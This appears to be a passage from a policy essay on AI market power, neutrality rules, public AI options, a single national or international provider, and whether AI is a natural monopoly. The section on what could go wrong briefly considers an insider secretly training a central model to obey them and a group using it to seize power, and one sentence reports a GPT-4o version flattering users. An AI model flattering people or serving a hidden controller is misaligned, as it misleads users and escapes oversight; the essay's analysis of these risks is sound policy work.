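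This is good evidence that a powerful supplier can hold back the businesses that depend on it, and that opening its network does not have to end its research. But it applies imperfectly to AI. A phone jack did the same thing every time, so a company could design an answering machine once and sell it for years. Models can behave differently even when their APIs are identical, so a developer who switches has to test the whole product again. Lawrence also credits routine network upgrades to competition between operators rather than to rules that made them share facilities. That is a reason to keep several model developers in business as well as to regulate how they treat their customers.

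The Telecommunications Act of 1996 worked less well. Congress let local telephone, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets and told the FCC to deal with the chokepoints that could keep competitors out. The FCC took more than a hundred actions to carry out the law. But, as Brookings puts it, "scale won": local cable operators merged into a couple of national companies, and AT&T largely reassembled itself.

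Brookings concludes that competition needs permanent supervision by an expert agency, which should first guarantee fair access and then deal with safety and other harms. The record also supports a more pessimistic reading. The telecommunications industry consolidated even though its expert agency had six decades of experience, and an AI regulator would start with none.

Brookings predicts that as models become harder to tell apart and less profitable, their developers will move into applications, where customers find it harder to leave. The Windsurf case fits this prediction closely. If the prediction holds, more startups will buy their main input from a direct competitor, and neutrality rules will matter more even if models become cheap.

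### A duty to serve and the freedom to refuse

Without an exception for dangerous uses, an AI company regulated as a common carrier would have to tell a paying customer how to make a virus more contagious, unless a law forbade the question.

The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic does not treat one customer worse than another if Claude declines to answer a question no matter who asks it. Anthropic could also keep limiting Mythos 5.2 to approved users under a neutrality law if it published the criteria and accepted everyone who met them. The difficulty arises when a company uses its own judgement about a particular customer.

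*AI Neutrality* deals with this through a list of exceptions. Providers would not have to serve companies that foreign adversaries control, or that the government has sanctioned or identified as security risks. The bill is also evidently meant to let providers guard against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity, but its literal wording says that they have no duty to do so. Correcting the wording would still leave a gap, because a biology student who asks a dangerous question may be neither malicious nor a criminal. A provider that refused to answer would have to argue that its refusal was reasonable.

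*An Antimonopoly Approach* discusses two stronger measures. Lawmakers could make cloud or model companies liable for what their customers do, which would push the companies to screen customers before selling to them. Or lawmakers could require users to hold a licence, so that only people with training had access. Liability conflicts with a duty to serve, because it gives companies a reason to turn away anyone who looks risky. A licence avoids that problem, because a public authority would decide who gets access and the company would have to respect its decision. But requiring a licence for everyday uses, such as help with a letter to a landlord, would be unreasonable, so licensing would make sense only for the most dangerous capabilities.

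Lawrence finds some reassurance in the telephone system, where open access and competition have not prevented companies from cooperating with law enforcement. The three large American mobile operators together receive thousands of law enforcement requests a day, under statutes that specify what the police may ask for and when a judge must review it. Both sides had to invest in staff and systems to handle these requests. But a telephone company usually hands over records after a suspect has made the call, while an AI company has to decide within seconds whether to answer a user.

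People also disagree about which refusals are about safety. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, saying that Parler could not effectively remove posts that encouraged violence. Nie and colleagues use the case to argue that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Someone who agreed with Amazon would call its decision a responsible refusal. Utility law would let a regulator or a court make the final decision, though the disagreement would continue.

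Sometimes the government wants the service stopped. The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* reports that on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing its newest models, Anthropic suspended customers' access to them because of a government order. The Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access, citing national security, and it lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The neutrality bill would not have helped those customers, because it lets companies obey other laws.

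### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no American statute imposed public-utility duties on companies that sell AI models. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which makes legal software using OpenAI's models and others. In their January paper *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan saw no legal barrier to OpenAI favouring Harvey over other legal startups.

States have passed safety laws instead of public-utility rules. California and New York require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Illinois will soon require independent audits, and California will soon begin approving organisations that verify AI risks. A company could obey all of these laws and still cut off a customer's access to its models, as happened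 to Windsurf.

Voluntary commitments, such as OpenAI's "Right to AI", are even weaker. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, but Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, under the supervision of a government agency. AI has no equivalent agency, and they want Congress to create one.

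A neutrality rule could take effect without a new act of Congress. The Federal Trade Commission could try to write one under its existing powers, but companies would almost certainly sue. Judges could order neutrality as a remedy in antitrust cases, but only for one developer at a time. Companies could also adopt it voluntarily, though they have little reason to without pressure. States may have more freedom to act, since California passed its own net neutrality law for broadband in 2018.

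The most ambitious federal proposal, the framework for a National AI Charter Act, would license AI companies and limit which businesses they can combine. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, released it on 1 October. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's permission to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). They would have to renew their charters every ten years and get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. No company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and chartered companies would have to stay out of search and social media.

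Jayapal was asked on 1 December whether Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud and its AI systems, and she said it would (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). But nobody has introduced the act as a bill, and the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many other businesses would face the same choice.

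## Public provision and a single central provider

Jayapal's charters would leave AI companies privately owned. A government could also supply AI itself, either through a modest service that competes with private ones or as the only organisation allowed to build the most capable models. These two forms of public provision have little in common except government ownership, and most of the arguments about a government monopoly do not apply to a competing public service.

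### A public service beside the private ones

A public option for AI could provide cheap computing capacity for researchers and startups, a model that anyone can use, or both. Private companies would still set their own prices, but their customers could use the public option instead. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) includes fair and universal access to AI among the issues that politicians have neglected.

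Governments already spend money on public AI. Sitaraman and Parek (2025) compare nine of them in *The Global Rise of Public AI* and find four models: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. Only some of these governments run the service themselves. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* adds that some approaches build the state's capacity, while others risk entrenching monopolies.

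The American case shows how easily a public programme can end up relying on private suppliers. In 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource to give university researchers computing time and data, and asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, partly with donations. Nvidia promised $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits.

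Europe has bought more of its own machines. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, with a budget of about €500 million, has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips. Switzerland's Alps has more than 10,000. Together they have fewer chips than the roughly 50,000 covered by a single lease that Anthropic let lapse in November 2026, and climate scientists, physicists and many other researchers also need to use them.

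Alps produced one of the best-known public models. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model whose makers also published its training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic this took:

*training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

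OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. That is three times as many as Apertus, and GPT-4 came out two and a half years earlier, so Apertus was well behind the frontier when it was released. It could still write the tenant's letter to her landlord, and a Swiss hospital can run it on its own computers without asking any company's permission. The telecoms company Swisscom offers it to businesses, and a non-profit service called the Public AI Inference Utility runs it for people elsewhere.

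Neither machine would help customers much in a shortage like the one in which Google limited Meta. A public cloud acting as a supplier of last resort would need chips that sit idle most of the time, and idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones. Electricity systems likewise pay some power stations to wait in reserve for shortages. A government would have to decide how much to spend on this insurance, and research budgets are a poor source of funding for it.

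A crash in the AI industry might make computing capacity cheaper. Under one proposal, the government would buy data centres from bankrupt owners and turn them into a public cloud. Congress did something similar in the 1970s when it combined several bankrupt north-eastern railways into Conrail. The government spent heavily on repairs and sold the company to investors in 1987.

A data centre bought cheaply after a crash would be a less durable bargain than a railway. The building and its grid connection last for decades, but its chips may be out of date within a few years, and the government would have to replace them at full price. The crash would also leave private companies with spare capacity to sell cheaply, so the public cloud would open when customers least needed it. The best reason to buy would be to have the sites and power connections ready for the next shortage.

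### How a government would acquire an AI industry

Some people think a public option is far too little. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that its current owners should not control it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders floated partial public ownership in June 2026. However, owning shares in a company need not give the state any say in running it.

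A full national provider would need models, computing capacity and people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways a government could start one: nationalise the existing developers, build its own project, or partner with private companies.

Nationalising AI companies by buying them would be expensive. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, and the companies that train frontier models would cost far more. Seizing them would be cheaper, but only if the courts allowed it. The Supreme Court ruled that President Truman acted unlawfully when he seized American steel mills in 1952, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The Trump administration has so far taken its stakes in companies, including the chipmaker Intel, with their consent.

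Even if Congress authorized the government to take a developer's property, the government would owe compensation. In a case that Lawfare describes, xAI argued that a California law requiring it to disclose information about its training data took its trade secrets without compensation. A judge refused to block the law because the general descriptions it required did not threaten any secrets. A developer would have a much stronger claim if the government took its model's parameters, because the parameters are themselves the secret.

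Computing capacity might be easier to get. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the US president control the distribution of essential materials and services and make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. A president who used it to direct enough chips to one project could make frontier training impossible anywhere else without nationalising any company. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this.

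The Pentagon came close to testing the Defense Production Act in February 2026. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Rozenshtein finds the law ambiguous in ways that could help either side. That Friday, Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, considers this an attempt to destroy the company.

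The researchers would be hardest to acquire, because a government can order a company to hand over files but cannot make its staff stay and do good work. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* points out that much of what they know has never been written down. Google paid $2.4 billion in the deal that brought it a few of Windsurf's leaders. A public agency on civil service pay could not compete with that, so a national provider would probably hire existing labs as contractors, which would leave those labs with a good deal of power over it.

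The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will move towards control in stages rather than through a sudden takeover. The government would first require reports and tests, then require permission for some training runs or releases, and later start to direct capacity and move development into secure facilities. The companies could remain private throughout, like weapons manufacturers. A June 2026 executive order on early government access to new models fits the first stage, although the companies take part voluntarily.

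### Governing, funding and sharing a national provider

Hastings-Woodhouse gives one of the more detailed accounts of how to govern a central project, though she does not argue for one. She models its oversight board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. All must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and at most three may belong to the same party. The AI version would consist of civilians who understand catastrophic risks from AI. Congress would give it the power to stop the project from training a larger model or deploying a new one internally.

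At each of several checkpoints, the project's technical staff would have to present evidence that the model was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree before work continued. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, as any worker can stop the line at a Toyota factory. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people. A separate inspector general would check whether staff followed the rules.

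Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to questions of technical safety. A provider that supplied a whole country would also need someone to set prices and decide who gets capacity in a shortage, and experts on runaway AI have no special skill in that. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity supplier, offers a model for making these decisions. The president nominates its nine directors and the Senate confirms them. The authority has paid for its power system from electricity sales and borrowing since 1959.

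An AI provider could also borrow to build data centres and repay the debt from customers' bills. Taxes would suit early research better, since nobody can promise that a training run will produce something customers want. Congress would have more control if it voted the money every year, but the provider would find it harder to order chips and power years in advance.

The provider would then have to divide its capacity, and the way it did so would affect prices. Suppose it costs $60 billion a year to run. The military gets 20% of the capacity and pays the average cost, $12 billion. Citizens get another 20% free. Businesses use the remaining 60% and have to cover the other $48 billion, so they pay a third more than average cost:

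*business price ÷ average cost = $48 billion ÷ (60% of $60 billion) = 1.33*

A sole provider could charge businesses extra in this way without losing them to competitors, which is an advantage if universal access is the goal. But each group would lobby for a larger share. The military would have the strongest claim in a crisis, when citizens and businesses might need the service most, so the law would have to set in advance how much the military could take.

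### A single provider for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most centralised proposal, an international body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. Cloud companies would enforce the ban because they already track how much computing their customers use. Members would also restrict chip exports to countries that refused to join or broke the rules.

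MAGIC would proceed slowly. It would first try to build models that match existing ones and are provably safe, and would move on to more capable ones only if it succeeded. The first benefits would be scientific, such as new medicines, which the consortium could share with every member at little cost. *Taking control* (2023) also pairs MAGIC with a global cap on computation, so that the consortium could do its research without racing.

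It is hard to picture MAGIC as a supplier, because its researchers would work under strict secrecy on computers cut off from the internet, while a utility has to answer millions of requests a day from people it knows nothing about. To get around this, the paper suggests that MAGIC could run a "compute bank", which outsiders would use remotely under supervision, or that member states could deploy finished models after safety checks. It says that members would share the economic gains fairly but gives no formula, and it sets aside the question of whether governments would agree to such a ban.

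Belfield suggests a more gradual route, in which the United States and its allies would start with a pilot project run jointly with companies. If it worked, they would increase investment, then bring in the remaining private projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join. He thinks this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project led by one country or by large technology companies.

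### Shares and votes at Intelsat

Governments once shared ownership of a valuable new technology through the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI.

In 1964 the United States had the best communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. It shared ownership with allies because it wanted to win support in developing countries during the Cold War and expected that AT&T would otherwise build a private network serving only rich countries. Members put up capital and paid to use the system. In return they received satellite service, a profit on their investment and access to the technology.

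A private company called COMSAT managed the system and hired other firms to develop the satellites. Telephone and telegraph carriers owned half of COMSAT's shares and the public owned the other half. Each group had six seats on COMSAT's board, and the U.S. president appointed three more directors.

Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. The requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days for some of these decisions, so Europe could not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

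MacAskill later based a detailed proposal on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The table compares the proposal with Intelsat's two sets of rules.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What votes depend on | Use of the system | Use of the system | Share of ownership |
| US votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
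| Major decisions | US plus 12.5% of votes, later 8.5% for some | Several bodies with different voting rules | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Who does the work | COMSAT and its contractors | Intelsat, after a transition | One or more AI companies under contract |

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The eight founders besides the United States would own 15% between them. Another 10% would belong to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Half the data centres would be in the United States. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold an encrypted part of each model, and nobody could use the model unless six of the nine agreed to unlock it.

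Companies could own shares but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 points of the 77% of shares that carry votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. The only remaining check on American control of major decisions would be the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree, which the draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out. The drafters could easily correct this, but it shows how much the balance of power depends on details.

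The finances also differ from those of a utility that sells at cost. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares and receive profits. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, so the American share of one run would be at least $520 billion. If the project later earned $100 billion a year, the 10% reserved for countries that gave up frontier training would come to about $1.20 a year for each person on Earth. Governments would receive that money and decide whether to pass it on.

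### The case for one provider

The best argument for a single provider is about safety more than price. Companies that race to release the best model have a reason to cut corners on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious company was overtaking it. A government project could decide when to stop and keep to that decision without losing customers to a domestic competitor.

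Security is another reason for a single project, which would have fewer systems to protect and closer help from government agencies. A spy who copies the file containing a model's parameters gets most of what the developer paid for. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of protection and says that no company had reached the third in 2024, so none could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services.

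A single provider would also avoid paying several times to train similar models. It could be more accountable to the public than a company, too. Google never had to explain why it limited Meta, but auditors and elected representatives could demand that kind of explanation from a public agency.

That last advantage depends on openness, which conflicts with security. A project that guarded its models like nuclear secrets would have good reason to hide how it used its capacity, and much of what auditors found would be classified. Citizens might learn less about it than they now learn about companies that publish test results to impress customers.

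Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson also question the argument about racing in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies. But they argue that regulation could achieve some of the same reduction, and that competition benefits safety because companies examine one another's models and try to look more responsible than their rivals.

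The effect on the race with China could go either way. If the United States pooled its chips, it might get far enough ahead to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by pooling its own, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause. Bureaucracy might also cancel out any speed gained by pooling.

They are unsure, for similar reasons, whether a single project would be more secure. It would be harder to steal from, but spies would try harder because it would hold everything worth stealing. The government could also help several companies protect their models, or require them to do it themselves.

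### What could go wrong

When Anthropic suspended its newest models on a government order in June 2026, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google, but with a single provider they would have had to wait. If that provider's model were wrong about a common drug interaction, every hospital in the country would get the same wrong answer and have no rival model to check it against. Intelsat for AGI would add another risk by giving the leaders of all nine founding countries access to switches that shut down its data centres. The switches are a sensible defence against an American takeover, but hospitals and banks would depend on nine governments not to use them.

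A sole provider would have less reason to improve or cut its prices because it would have no competitors. When Anthropic cut its prices in November 2026, for example, OpenAI had a rival's price to match. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try them, while officials would have to pick winners in advance. The objection is weaker against a public option, which leaves private firms in place, and weaker still if the alternative to a public monopoly is a private one.

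Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have more advanced AI than anyone else in the West and no commercial need to share it. It would also work closely with the government, so the two centres of power would nearly merge. Someone inside the project might secretly train the model to obey them, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice. In the worst case, a small group could use the system to seize control of the country and would be very hard to remove.

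In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was able to refuse to let the military use its models for mass surveillance, though refusing hurt the company badly. If the government owned the model, no supplier could refuse it. People who trust elected officials more than company executives may prefer this. But courts and legislatures would then have to restrain the government on their own, even though the project's details would be largely secret.

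Good design could reduce these dangers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the central project could handle only the first and largest stage of training and safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. This would resemble the split between delivering electricity and selling it. The law could also forbid the project from lobbying or investing in the media.

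They doubt that such limits would last. Competition pushes companies to share their best models without outside enforcement, because a company that hoards its best model loses business to its rivals. A rule that makes a monopoly share its models works only while someone is strong enough to enforce it, and the monopoly would be growing stronger. They tentatively conclude that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, though they think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

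MacAskill tentatively concludes instead that a coalition of democracies would be the best feasible way to manage the arrival of AI far beyond human ability, partly because the members would restrain one another. He also lists concentration of power among his main doubts, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They differ mainly on whether eight allies with 15% of the shares could restrain the United States once the project had succeeded. The example of Intelsat doesn't settle this question, because communications satellites never gave their owner the power to ignore the other shareholders.

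### Rivals and models already in circulation

A plan for one provider works only if nobody else can offer something as good. Intelsat was lucky that its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, did not start until 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat therefore kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. It then lost customers to national and regional satellites and to fibre-optic cables.

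Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rule against price discrimination meant that poor countries paid less too. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, that was one reason rich countries stopped supporting the organisation, which became a private company in 2001. An AI provider that charged the same price everywhere could face the same pressure once customers in its most profitable markets had another choice.

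China already has frontier developers of its own, so an American monopoly would hold only in countries that agreed to respect it. The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government has little need to nationalise these developers, because it can steer them through licences, purchasing and access to computing capacity. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who made the companies valuable.

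Many of China's models are open-weight, so a foreign customer can download one and run it without relying on the Chinese or American government. The Cairo Review predicts that these models will become more attractive each time Washington interferes with access to American models, as it did in June 2026. A central provider that turned away foreign customers, or served them only with spare capacity, would push more of them towards Chinese models.

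A treaty can only limit the training of new models, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The lower the limit, the stronger the provider's monopoly. MAGIC suggested a limit so low that Apertus, a university model well behind the frontier, used about six times the computation it would have allowed. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, about 160 times what Apertus used, and would allow much larger runs with permission.

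Either limit would have to change over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so models outside the monopoly would keep improving under a fixed limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their limit as less computation was needed. The ban would then gradually reach smaller projects, including more universities and public options, and governments would need to monitor more computers to enforce it.

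Under the higher limit, the central provider would have to compete with free models on everyday work. If a free model could write the tenant's letter well enough, the provider could charge her very little for it. It could charge monopoly prices only for tasks that needed its best models, such as designing a drug or defending a power grid. Governments would also be most reluctant to sell those capabilities to everyone.

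## Whether AI is a natural monopoly

If AI is a natural monopoly, competition between suppliers wastes money, and the choice is between a regulated monopoly and a public one. Scholars disagree about whether AI is a natural monopoly, partly because they measure its costs differently.

### The cost test

Let *C(Q)* be the lowest cost of producing a quantity *Q*. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can produce the whole quantity for less than two firms could, however they split it:

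*C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)*

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib apply this test to AI in their essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026). They take it from a 1977 paper by the economist William Baumol. According to Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*, textbooks had previously used a simpler test, which was whether average cost kept falling over the whole range of demand.

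High fixed costs are not enough to pass Baumol's test. In Goldstein and Salib's example, a ping-pong ball factory costs $10 million to build and can make 100 million balls a year. If the world wants 100 million balls a year, a second factory is a waste. If it wants 200 million, it needs two factories, and two firms with one factory each spend the same $20 million as one firm with two.

The example fits data centres better than models. A data centre can handle only so many requests, so growing demand requires another one, whoever owns it. But a developer can keep using the same model to meet growing demand, because copying its parameters to a new data centre costs almost nothing. If training costs *F* and each request costs *c* to run, one developer spends *F + cQ* to serve *Q* requests, while two developers with equally good models spend a combined *2F + cQ*. One developer is therefore cheaper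 by *F*, no matter how large the market grows.

On a literal reading, then, AI passes the test. But the saving may be small:

*share of cost saved by having one developer = F ÷ (2F + cQ)*

Whether AI is a natural monopoly depends mainly on how large its fixed costs are compared with its other costs. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on training a model and together spend $5 billion on running them. A single developer serving the same customers would save 14%. If running costs rose to $50 billion, it would save only 2%, which is a poor reason to give up competition. The calculation also assumes that customers see no difference between the two models. McNish complains that economists have turned natural monopoly into "a unicorn", something they can describe but never find, and he proposes a five-part test instead.

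### The case for natural monopoly

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), written before ChatGPT existed, Narechania made the legal case that some machine-learning applications "may be" natural monopolies, particularly where development is very expensive and network effects are strong.

He had two reasons. The average computing cost of each query keeps falling as use grows, and the first product on the market gains an advantage from user data. It learns from its customers' queries, which improves its answers and attracts more customers, who supply more data. A rival that starts later lacks those queries. *An Antimonopoly Approach* applies both reasons to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and concludes that many fields may have room for only one or a few of them.

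Narechania also saw a limit to the cost argument. He concedes, in a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, that the fixed costs of software are "not all that high" in absolute terms compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid. A later summary of his views, *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, allows that AI may be a natural oligopoly instead.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) base their argument much less on user data and consider network effects "relatively minor" compared with economies of scale. They also point to economies of scope, which arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in software with only small adjustments, so a company that has trained a model for one market can enter another cheaply.

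Early developers had already secured chips, data and researchers, and a newcomer would have to hire people away from them. Vipra and Korinek also expected this to give early developers an advantage, but one that would last only if the leader kept spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. OpenAI was the clear leader when they wrote in 2023. It has spent heavily since, but businesses now spend more on Anthropic's models, so being first has been less of an advantage than they feared.

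In their view, the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, while competition among less capable models should be intense.

### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib accept that training a world-leading model is enormously expensive. They argue that the expense does not keep competitors out, because a company can build one nearly as good a few months later for far less.

One reason is the way ability grows with computing. The error a model makes in predicting text falls as a power of the computation used to train it:

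*error ∝ computation^(−a)*

If *a* is 0.05, a rival that uses a tenth of the leader's computation has an error only 12% higher. That helps followers, though 12% more error in predicting text may make a large difference to whether a model's code works.

Training also gets cheaper. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. They compare this to a hypothetical nineteenth-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved as quickly. The first company would have had a monopoly for a few years, until a competitor could build the same line for a fraction of the price.

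Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib say the two releases were a year apart, but the gap was 21 months. If training costs had halved every eight months, $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million in that time, so DeepSeek's reported cost was below the trend.

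Critics object that the $5 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 leaves out the research needed to discover how to train it so cheaply. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's $100 million figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method for about $5 million. This answers the objection for a company that only wants to copy V3, but one that wants to stay a few months behind the leader has to keep paying for research, because it needs a new method for each new model.

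Goldstein and Salib's next claim, that fixed costs are small compared with the market, has the same problem. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5, and inference costs of around $5 billion, with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. The revenue estimate was accurate, but OpenAI's costs that year came to $34 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses mostly to spending on research and growth. They may be right, but research is also a fixed cost, and a developer that stops paying for it soon has an outdated model.

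Fixed costs also tend to grow with the market. Each training run of GPT-3 reportedly cost $10 million to $12 million, about a tenth as much as GPT-4. What limits the number of developers is the yearly cost of keeping up:

*number of frontier developers ≤ (revenue − running costs) ÷ yearly cost of staying at the frontier*

Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year, running the models costs $80 billion, and each developer needs $40 billion for research and training. The remaining $120 billion can support three developers. If customer spending and running costs both double while each developer's research and training costs stay the same, the market can support six. If developers respond to the larger market by doubling their research and training budgets, it can still support three.

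Goldstein and Salib's argument about user data is stronger. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Developers therefore need good problems, and virtual environments for the model to work in, more than records of users' conversations. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when a version of GPT-4o began flattering people. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) likewise finds regulators' fears about data "unjustified and overstated".

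User data could become important again as models take on practical work. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning to be an electrician by watching video and directing a person's hands. But they point out that the developer might have to pay that person, who would be more like a teacher than a customer.

### Prices

Falling prices are part of their evidence that competition already works. They report that OpenAI's best public model in January 2025, o3, cost $10 per million input tokens, and that GPT-5, a better model, cost $1.25 in August, one-eighth as much.

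The prices are right, but the January date is wrong. OpenAI released only a smaller model, o3-mini, that month. The full o3 came out in April, and OpenAI cut its price to $2 in June, before GPT-5 appeared. The eightfold fall therefore took less than four months, but it applied only to input. The price of output, which makes up much of a typical bill, fell from $40 to $10.

The downward trend in frontier prices has since reversed. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, more than six times as much as GPT-5 did. It is also a far better model, and customers who need only GPT-5's abilities can buy them for much less. Competition has greatly lowered the price of what AI could do a year earlier, but the price of the newest abilities depends on how many companies can offer them.

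### The market in late 2026

Three companies dominate AI sales to businesses, and the third is falling behind. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, estimates each developer's share of business spending on model APIs. It draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American executives. Yue (2026) reports the results in a Chinese newspaper article, *Global enterprise AI spending reaches $176.8 billion*.

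| Developer | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

Antitrust agencies often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. By this measure, the API market rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100 in a year.

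Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and other surveys rank the companies differently. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that of 162 businesses that named their main platform for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. The two surveys measure different things, since a company can build on OpenAI's platform and still spend more on Anthropic's models. The same three developers lead in both surveys.

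The ranking among the three has been unstable. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI since 2023 but had a weak summer this year. Its revenue still rose 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers slow for Anthropic and blames on models that had lost ground to OpenAI's. It is hard to exploit customers for long when they switch that readily. Newcomers have found it much harder to break in, and no developer founded after Anthropic, which started in 2021, has joined the top three.

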